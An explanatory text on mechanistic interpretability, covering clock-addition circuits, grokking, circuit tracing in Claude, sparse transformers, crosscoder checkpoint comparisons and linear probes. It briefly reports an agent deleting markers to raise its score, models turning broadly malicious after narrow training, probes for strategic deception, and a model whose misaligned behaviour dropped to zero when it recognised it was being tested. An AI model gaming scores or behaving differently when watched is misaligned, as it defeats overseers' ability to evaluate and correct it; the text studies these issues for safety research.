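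Making what a system learns readable often takes more labour without reducing performance. A chess champion had to spend time on Shapiro's trees, and the readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. Language models should reduce this labour as they take over more of the work, although the 2025 trial with circuits suggests that somebody still has to check whether people understand the result.

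### What these systems prove

Shapiro's trees for the pawn ending and AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs are counterexamples to the argument that learners must be opaque. Nobody wrote or foresaw the trees, yet chess players can follow them. The formula takes a few minutes to understand.

A defender could reply that the formula is only an output, and that the real capability is the ability to invent such formulas, which lies in the language model's weights. This is partly right. The formula would work just as well if someone deleted the model, so an engineer who only wants to know how jobs get assigned needs only the formula. But reading the formula isn't enough to understand how the system invents new ones. Turing's learning machine had fixed rules of learning that people had written and could read. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the learning procedure includes a neural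 network that is itself the product of learning and that nobody can read.

These systems also show only that some capabilities can be written in a readable form. No one has done this for vision or ordinary conversation, and a library of readable skills can still grow too large for people to follow, as XCON's rules did with only a dozen changes a day.

The agent that deleted its markers shows another limit of reading the code. The researchers could see exactly what it had changed and why its score went up, but they could not tell from the code what in the model had led it to propose the deletion, or whether it would propose something similar next time. Someone would have to look inside the network to find out.

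## Recovering what a trained neural network has learned

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out by examining its internal workings. Pomerleau did a little of this when he traced his van's swerve to the weights on the upper corners of the picture, but he had only four middle units to look at. A language model has billions of weights, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the part of the network that produces it, called a *circuit*.

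It isn't enough to find units that are active at the right moments, because the rest of the network may make no use of them. Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing the activity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Suppose someone thinks that a few units in a code-writing model record whether a piece of text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Three tests are possible:

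- Replace those units' activity with its average over a lot of ordinary code, which wipes out whatever they record about this piece of text. The model should no longer know which mark to close with.
- Do the same to every unit outside the proposed circuit. The model should still close the text correctly.
- Record the units' activity on text that opens with a single mark, and insert it while the model processes text that opens with a double one. The model should close with a single mark.

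If the output doesn't change as predicted, the proposed circuit is wrong or incomplete.

### Addition on a clock

The best-understood case is a small network that learned to add on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 7 is 4. One way to work this out is to turn the numbers into angles, at 30 degrees per hour, so 9 is 270 degrees and 7 is 210. The sum is 480 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 120, which is 4 o'clock.

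Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours. It was a small *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. Its *attention* layer moves information between the items in the input, and a layer of ordinary units then processes the result. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and gave it no hint about angles. They found that it had learned to use them anyway:

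1. The first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a dial. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of places the point moves round the dial when a goes up by 1.
2. The middle of the network combines the two inputs using the school formula cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine. This gives the position of the sum on the dial.
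3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score.

On a 12-hour clock, 4 would score 1 in the example above, and its neighbours 3 and 5 would score 0.87. With 113 hours, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network solves this by adding up the scores from five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 is next to the right one on the first dial but almost opposite it on the second, where it scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

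Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm because the activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were prominent in the first weights, and the later layers used five of those. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on a single frequency. The formula they predicted for the final scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in those scores.

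They then tested the explanation by altering the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of what the network was computing had mostly been making its predictions worse. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not reduce accuracy.

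A neural network acquired a method that nobody wrote into it or foresaw, and people later worked out the method from its weights. This is a good counterexample to the argument that learners must be opaque, and it comes from the type of system for which the argument seemed strongest. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the network does only one simple task, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

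### Progress that the test scores missed

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through the training run and look for it. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training sums when they removed those frequencies. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums, and removing the frequencies made no difference. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them raised the loss more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the new method even for sums it had already memorised. The test score hardly changed during this time. It jumped only when *weight decay*, a part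 of the learning procedure that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

In this case a capability that seemed to appear suddenly had been building up for most of the run. But the early signs were visible only to someone who knew what to measure, as with the smooth curves that Schaeffer and his co-authors found behind "emergent" abilities. The researchers got the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Most later measures of this kind have had the same limitation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers typically derive them from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

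### Other ways to do the same sums

Networks can learn clock addition in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock and found that some of them never add the angles.

These networks use the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 8. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the opposite direction, towards 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its halfway point on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the line that the halfway point is on determines the answer.

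The method should work poorly for numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the clock, because the point halfway between them is close to the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, but a different sum. The researchers confirmed this weakness when they left one pizza network with a single dial. It got only 33 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for numbers at certain distances from each other. Distance did not affect the accuracy of a network that added angles. With three dials, the pizza network got 91 per cent of sums right, because pairs that are opposite on one dial are not opposite on the others.

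A network's design largely determines which method it learns. The clock method adds angles, which requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs, and an attention layer can do this. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method.

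Many networks used neither. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the details of those for future work. Most of the networks in the study therefore performed clock addition, the field's showpiece, in a way that nobody had yet explained.

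### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can also help prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The researchers worked out how one of these networks performed the task, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. Each time a number increases by one, the attention layer gives it about 3.4 times as much weight, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as 40. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

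To prove how accurate a network is without understanding it, someone would have to try all 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. Anyone who understands the mechanism can group inputs that the network handles in much the same way and check only the worst case in each group. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers also proved that if such a network handles certain simpler inputs correctly, with at most three different numbers, it will handle the related inputs with four. The network gives numbers far below the largest so little weight that a proof can treat them all as one case. Each of these facts reduces the checking, so a better understanding allows a shorter proof.

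Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together the much smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
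| The same, with cruder handling of the worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is under five percentage points lower. The guarantees after that are much weaker. The networks are just as accurate as before, but a short proof has to assume the worst about everything it doesn't examine, including worst cases that can't occur together. The cruder version in the last row makes more of these impossible assumptions. Some short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

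Among proofs of the same length, those that relied on a more accurate simplification of the network gave better guarantees. The guarantee can therefore be used to score the explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. An ordinary intervention test shows that an explanation works on the inputs tested, whereas one of these proofs covers every input.

The main obstacle was the small, patternless leftovers in the weights. These do little harm in practice because they mostly don't reinforce one another, but the researchers could not find a short proof of that. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists. If they are right, a designer could understand everything of interest about a network and still have no short proof that it works. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

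### Tracing steps in Claude

The networks discussed so far each do one small, precisely defined job. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the steps in the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest model considered here. Anthropic released that model in October 2024, and it is well behind today's models.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The researchers therefore used a *replacement model*, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers trained 30 million artificial units, called *features*, to imitate the model's ordinary layers, with only a few active at a time. People can often name a feature by reading the text that activates it. For a given prompt, software draws a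 graph of which features influenced which, and the researchers group related features by hand.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested the pathway through Texas in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

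To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school and said it "carried the 1". Claude had learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had learned to add separately. Unlike MYCIN's answers to HOW, its account did not come from a record of the steps it had taken.

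The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared in unexpected places. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so the graphs contain "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The researchers also take the attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. The published cases, which are the successes, show that researchers can recover particular steps in a commercial model, but they are far from explaining how the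 model works.

Some work in 2026 has tried to reduce the labour. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that traces a circuit through a model's own units, groups them and describes each group in words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping from short descriptions of the features. On questions about capitals like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also had it label 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, and a model then picked out those that people might want to look at. The 97 per cent result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the middle step should be. Labels are harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer, and automatic grouping can't recover anything missing from the graph.

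### Networks built to be easier to read

Training can also discourage tangled mechanisms from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to write Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit was connected to just a few others.

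For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation has only nine connections. One unit detects that there is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention layer then uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

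Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model should close too few brackets. A test confirmed this, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Pomerleau learned about the grass only after his van had swerved, but these researchers found the fault by reading the mechanism, which is what a designer would most like interpretability to make possible.

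A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a given total size, a sparser model is easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think the method will never be efficient enough to produce a leading model. They took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely, and the models still spread some concepts over several units.

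Sparse models may be more useful as a guide to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they altered the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. They call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

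### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

In these examples, such as closing a bracket, the researchers already understood the task. A network that is better than people at something may contain ideas that people lack, and these are harder to recognise.

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be detected in its internal activity. But not everything in a strong network matches human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

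Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that people did not already have. They looked for patterns linked to its choice of one plan over another, and kept only those that seemed new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples. Then they tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on the same ideas, and then solved a new set.

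An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, which is impressive for people who have spent most of their lives studying chess. But four is a small sample, and judging from the percentages, each set probably had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain may be one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, which a test of ultra-strong learning would need. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from the second set happening to suit the players better.

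The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's moves, without having the idea explained in words. A player can pick up a pattern this way and still be unable to say why it works, much as doctors followed rules they could not justify. But the study is evidence that some of what looks like permanent opacity of justification in a superhuman system is knowledge that nobody has passed on yet.

### When several explanations fit

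*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an explanation that passes the tests is the only one that does, as researchers tend to assume. It uses networks so small that a computer could try a vast number of possible explanations.

One of the researchers' networks had two inputs, each 0 or 1, and learned to output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Simple logic can do this in several ways. A program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the first is 0 and the second 1. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network it did so.

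In a network with six middle units, a search for parts that could do the whole job alone found 85. Each part had, on average, about 536 different interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A second search started from two particular methods of doing the job and looked for places in the network where intervening had exactly the effect that the method predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, which included both methods. So even intervention tests, which are supposed to rule out explanations that merely sound good, did not single out one answer.

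This network had only four possible inputs (ignoring a little random noise), which may be why thousands of explanations fit them all. The clock-addition network had 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers to each, which gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell as a network learned more tasks at once, though only up to four tasks, but rose steeply with the size of the network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. Those layers had only three units each, so this is not much evidence about large networks in general. Méloux and colleagues accept that big language models might be different, but think that anyone who claims this should have to show it.

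Here, several incompatible accounts fit the same network. The clock and pizza networks, by contrast, were separate networks that used different methods, and measurements could tell them apart.

One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit the same network. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Similarly, a designer may be satisfied with any explanation that makes it possible to predict and control the network. Another reply is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit was not enough to narrow the explanations to one.

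Later papers have mostly made the problem look worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations which fit the existing data equally well can disagree completely about new inputs. That weakens the practical reply, because designers most need an explanation to be right about new inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they analyse a circuit, and concluded that the evidence for circuits does not hold up when those choices change. An explanation that depends on such choices would be weak evidence to give a regulator.

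The best remedy is probably to test the model on inputs for which the rival explanations predict different outputs. The long lists were such a test. If the sparse model had been counting brackets, the length of the list would have made no difference, but it was averaging them, so it gave wrong answers on the long lists.

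## What interpretability can promise while a system keeps learning

Most interpretability research examines a network that has stopped learning. If the network goes on learning, the explanation describes an old version, and someone has to find out whether it still holds. How much this matters depends on what people want from interpretability. Researchers have hoped to provide five different things:

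- a full description of the system, from which every output follows
- a check for one named property, such as whether the model is lying
- an explanation of one past output
- a report of what changed between two checkpoints
- a targeted repair

### A full description

In one sense the designer already has a full description, because the weights and the program that runs them determine every output. People want a shorter description they can use, like the formulas for the clock-addition network, but nobody has one for a large language model.

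The usual approach is to rebuild the model's internal activity from features that people can name. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two language models of different designs, and its best set of features recovered about 87 per cent of the variation in their activity. The other 13 per cent may include activity behind things the models rarely do. Such activity adds little to the total, so a set of features can miss it and still score well.

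Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about a model's neurons, which they find predictable and easy to describe briefly. But even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers. If each one had a good label, researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together, and further training could make the labels wrong.

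### A check for one property

A *linear probe* is a much more modest tool. It multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on simple honest and dishonest statements. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in their tests, but they did not consider this good enough for a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe like this will usually flag it and about 100 ordinary ones.

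A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained one to predict from a model's activity whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was right about 93 per cent of the time, but a rule that looked only at the last word before the verb was right 84.7 per cent of the time, presumably because the nouns between subject and verb in these sentences had the opposite number from the subject. To see how much a probe can achieve by memorising words, researchers often train a second one on random labels and count only the difference in accuracy between the two. Even then, the result shows only that the information is present in the model's activity, and the model may not use it.

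Further learning can also break a probe. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the training of two small language models. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their old directions. A probe aligned with the old direction would have picked up almost nothing afterwards. The features turned more slowly after that, so a later probe might last longer, but its users would have to keep testing it.

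### An explanation of one past output

The graphs that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps did not explain its attention patterns. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a behaviour of the same model that depended mainly on attention. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

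The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. To test this, they turned down only the refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. So they had found most of the cause, although the model still got about nine questions wrong. They present the work as preliminary.

These were short, similar questions, whereas an AI agent that does something alarming may have taken thousands of steps, and investigators must first work out which ones mattered. Tools that display what a model is representing partway through its computation may help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such tool by discarding groups of measurements that gave poor results. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. It still expresses them as tokens, so it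 may help less with an idea that has no convenient word.

### How to compare two checkpoints

A report of what has changed is the most useful of the five for a designer whose system keeps gaining capabilities. A designer who understood last month's version reasonably well might need only a list of the differences to understand this month's.

Comparing the weights directly is not much use, because training changes nearly all of them a little. Nor can researchers simply find features in each checkpoint separately, since feature 812 in one list has nothing to do with feature 812 in the other. A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by learning a single list of features for all the checkpoints at once:

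1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activity at the same layer.
2. Combine the recordings into one list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero.
3. Give each checkpoint θ its own decoder, a table W^θ with one column of numbers for each feature. Use it to rebuild that checkpoint's activity as W^θ·f + b^θ, where b^θ is a constant.
4. Adjust everything to reduce the errors in rebuilding, plus a penalty of fᵢ × ‖Wᵢ^θ‖ for each feature i at each checkpoint. Here ‖Wᵢ^θ‖ is the length of the feature's column, treated as an arrow.

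All the checkpoints share the strengths f, so differences between them have to appear in the columns. If a feature does not help to rebuild an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column there to almost nothing. When the column grows at a later checkpoint, the feature has appeared. For two checkpoints, researchers often calculate

‖Wᵢ²‖ / (‖Wᵢ¹‖ + ‖Wᵢ²‖),

which is 0.5 for a feature that is equally strong in both and close to 1 for a new one. Lengths of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, give 0.9.

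Ge and colleagues tested whether a column's length measures how strongly a feature is present. They trained separate probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint, and the probes' errors fell as the columns grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

A feature can be present without affecting the task that someone cares about. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore estimates how much switching a feature off would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compares the effect across checkpoints. One feature that responds to "man" had 52 per cent of its total effect at the first of three checkpoints, 1 per cent at the second and 46 per cent at the third. Someone who compared only the first and third would have missed the drop in its effect at the second.

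### When concepts form

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published many saved copies from training. At first the models mostly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Most features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. *Induction* features, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

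More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, so it is a weak predictor of when a given concept will appear.

Features can change a lot while test scores stay the same. Bayazit and colleagues found that a Pythia model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then levelled off, but its features kept changing. Early features responded to word endings such as "-ans", as in "vans", while later ones responded to whole classes, such as plural nouns for people or nouns formed from verbs. In a multilingual model, separate features for different languages gradually merged into shared ones. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the models had stopped learning about agreement.

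Test scores can also mislead us about when a model learned something. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the *readout*, the last table of weights, which turns a model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. They gave an early Pythia checkpoint the words "The keys to the cabinet", and it scored "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal activity through the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher. The activity already contained something useful about the plural subject, but the early readout did not turn it into a higher score for "are".

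They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed this gap sooner and had little effect on the final loss. So one model may pass a test before another mainly because its readout developed earlier.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that training was working on a concept. The *gradient* of the loss gives the direction in which a small change in the model's activity would alter the loss most. They measured the share of the gradient that lay along the directions encoding a concept and compared it with the share expected for random directions. If a concept takes up 15 of 1,024 dimensions, the expected share is about 1.5 per cent, so a share of 6 per cent is four times as large. They put this ratio on a scale where each doubling adds 1, then subtracted the figure for a control task with random labels to get what they call *Concept Energy*.

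They followed 12 concepts and compared the timing of the peak in Concept Energy with the time when probes for the concept improved fastest. The answer depended heavily on what they counted as the peak:

| Measure of Concept Energy's timing | Smaller model: earlier, same, later | Larger model: earlier, same, later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest peak | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
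| When half the total has built up | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

Concept Energy looks like a good early warning under the first definition but a nearly useless one under the last. Wang and colleagues chose the first because their hypothesis was about the first time training works on a concept. That is a fair reason, but nearly half the curves had more than one peak, and someone watching a live training run would not know which peak mattered.

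Internal signs did come well before behaviour in their test of subject–verb agreement. The probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, but the model's accuracy on a grammar test rose fastest only around step 1,414. As with the clock-addition network, only someone who had already thought of the concept could have seen the warning.

### When a comparison finds something unexpected

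Comparing checkpoints is more valuable when it reveals a change that nobody had thought to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. They compared the models' features before and after this training and found that a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. This is the best result so far for checkpoint comparison, because it partly explains a surprising change. But the researchers already knew that the models had become malicious, so they knew which of the many differences to look for.

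Other work has extended the method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, using a version of the crosscoder better suited to finding features that only one of them has. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how to follow features through a model that learns several tasks in sequence, which is closer to a system that keeps learning after release.

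### What the comparisons miss

A crosscoder sometimes makes a feature look new when it was already weakly present in the old checkpoint. Including the feature there would reduce the rebuilding error by less than it would add to the penalty, so training sets the feature's column for that checkpoint to zero. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues described this fault in 2025, along with a related one in which a shared concept splits into two features that each seem to belong to one model. They found that a different way of keeping features sparse largely avoids both faults.

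A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and treat two different features as one shared feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* forced some features to be shared, and these had nearly the same direction in both models. Many others that the crosscoder classed as shared did not, and a few pointed in exactly opposite directions. Ge and colleagues expect serious mismatches to be rare between checkpoints of one model, because mismatched features make the activity harder to rebuild, and their own features seemed consistent. The MoE and dense models had different designs, which makes matching harder.

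A crosscoder also learns only from the text that researchers run through the checkpoints. If a new ability appears only in response to a rare kind of request, and the sample contains no such request, the crosscoder can't learn the feature. Most of these studies cover one middle layer. A model could gain an ability by combining old features in a new way in another layer, and the list of features might hardly change.

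Comparing more checkpoints takes more computation. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor. That is a modest amount, but they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights. They also warn that early checkpoints are hard to interpret and that naming features is partly subjective.

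### A targeted repair

The simplest repair is *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activity or subtract one while the model runs. Goel and colleagues' adjustment shows how much effect one feature can have, and why a narrow test can make a repair look better than it is. The refusal feature is presumably useful when people make dangerous requests, so turning it down everywhere could do more harm than a few wrong answers.

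Finding where something happens in a model does not always show where to fix it. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tests for locating a fact in a language model were a poor guide to which layer was best to edit to change that fact. The OpenAI team restored good behaviour in its malicious models by training them on a few hundred good examples, without having to change any particular feature by hand.

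Further learning can make a repair ineffective. When Ge and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features were the most important at different points in training. If someone had disabled one to change the model's behaviour, another might have replaced it a few thousand steps later.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Most of these methods search for the parts of a network that matter. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard such searches are in plain layered networks. One problem they studied is deciding whether some set of at most k units can, on its own, produce the network's output for a given input. This problem is NP-complete, as is verifying a network's outputs, so no known method solves every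 case quickly. A network of only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of units, or about 10³⁰.

Finding a small set that works for every input is at least as hard, because even checking a proposed set may take too long. Finding a small set of units to remove or alter to change the output is also hard. In many cases, these problems stay hard even if we accept a circuit that is only roughly the smallest, or consider only networks with few layers.

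Some more modest questions are easy to answer. Suppose someone wants to find a working circuit in a network of 1,000 units, and the circuit must include at least one unit it can't do without. They put the units in any order and remove the first 500. If the output stays the same, they remove more, and if it changes, they put some back. By halving the range each time, they need only about ten tests to find a point where the output is still the same but removing the next unit would change it. The resulting circuit might still have 900 units when 20 would be enough. It is also easy to find units that respond to every input in one set and to none in another.

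As with verification, the hardness results concern the worst cases, and a trained network may be much easier to search. But nobody has proved that trained networks are generally easy, so a search that usually works well may still miss a smaller circuit or a second one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this with automatic searches whose results come with proofs. Designers can also choose networks that are easier to search, as they did with sparse models.

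### What internal evidence adds to testing

A designer could instead rely on testing alone. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

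That bound may be too loose for a service that answers a million requests a day, which could fail 1,000 times a day and still be within it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and strictly speaking, a new checkpoint would need its own set of trials.

The bound also covers only inputs like the ones tried. The researchers predicted from the sparse model's mechanism that it would make a mistake with very long lists of numbers. Testing it on three thousand short lists would not have revealed this mistake. Testers can use internal evidence to find inputs they would not have thought of.

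A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, and testers can't easily see this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recounts an example. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. When its researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of being tested, the rate rose to 8 per cent. Subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, so the rate in ordinary use is not necessarily 8 per cent, but the zero was clearly misleading.

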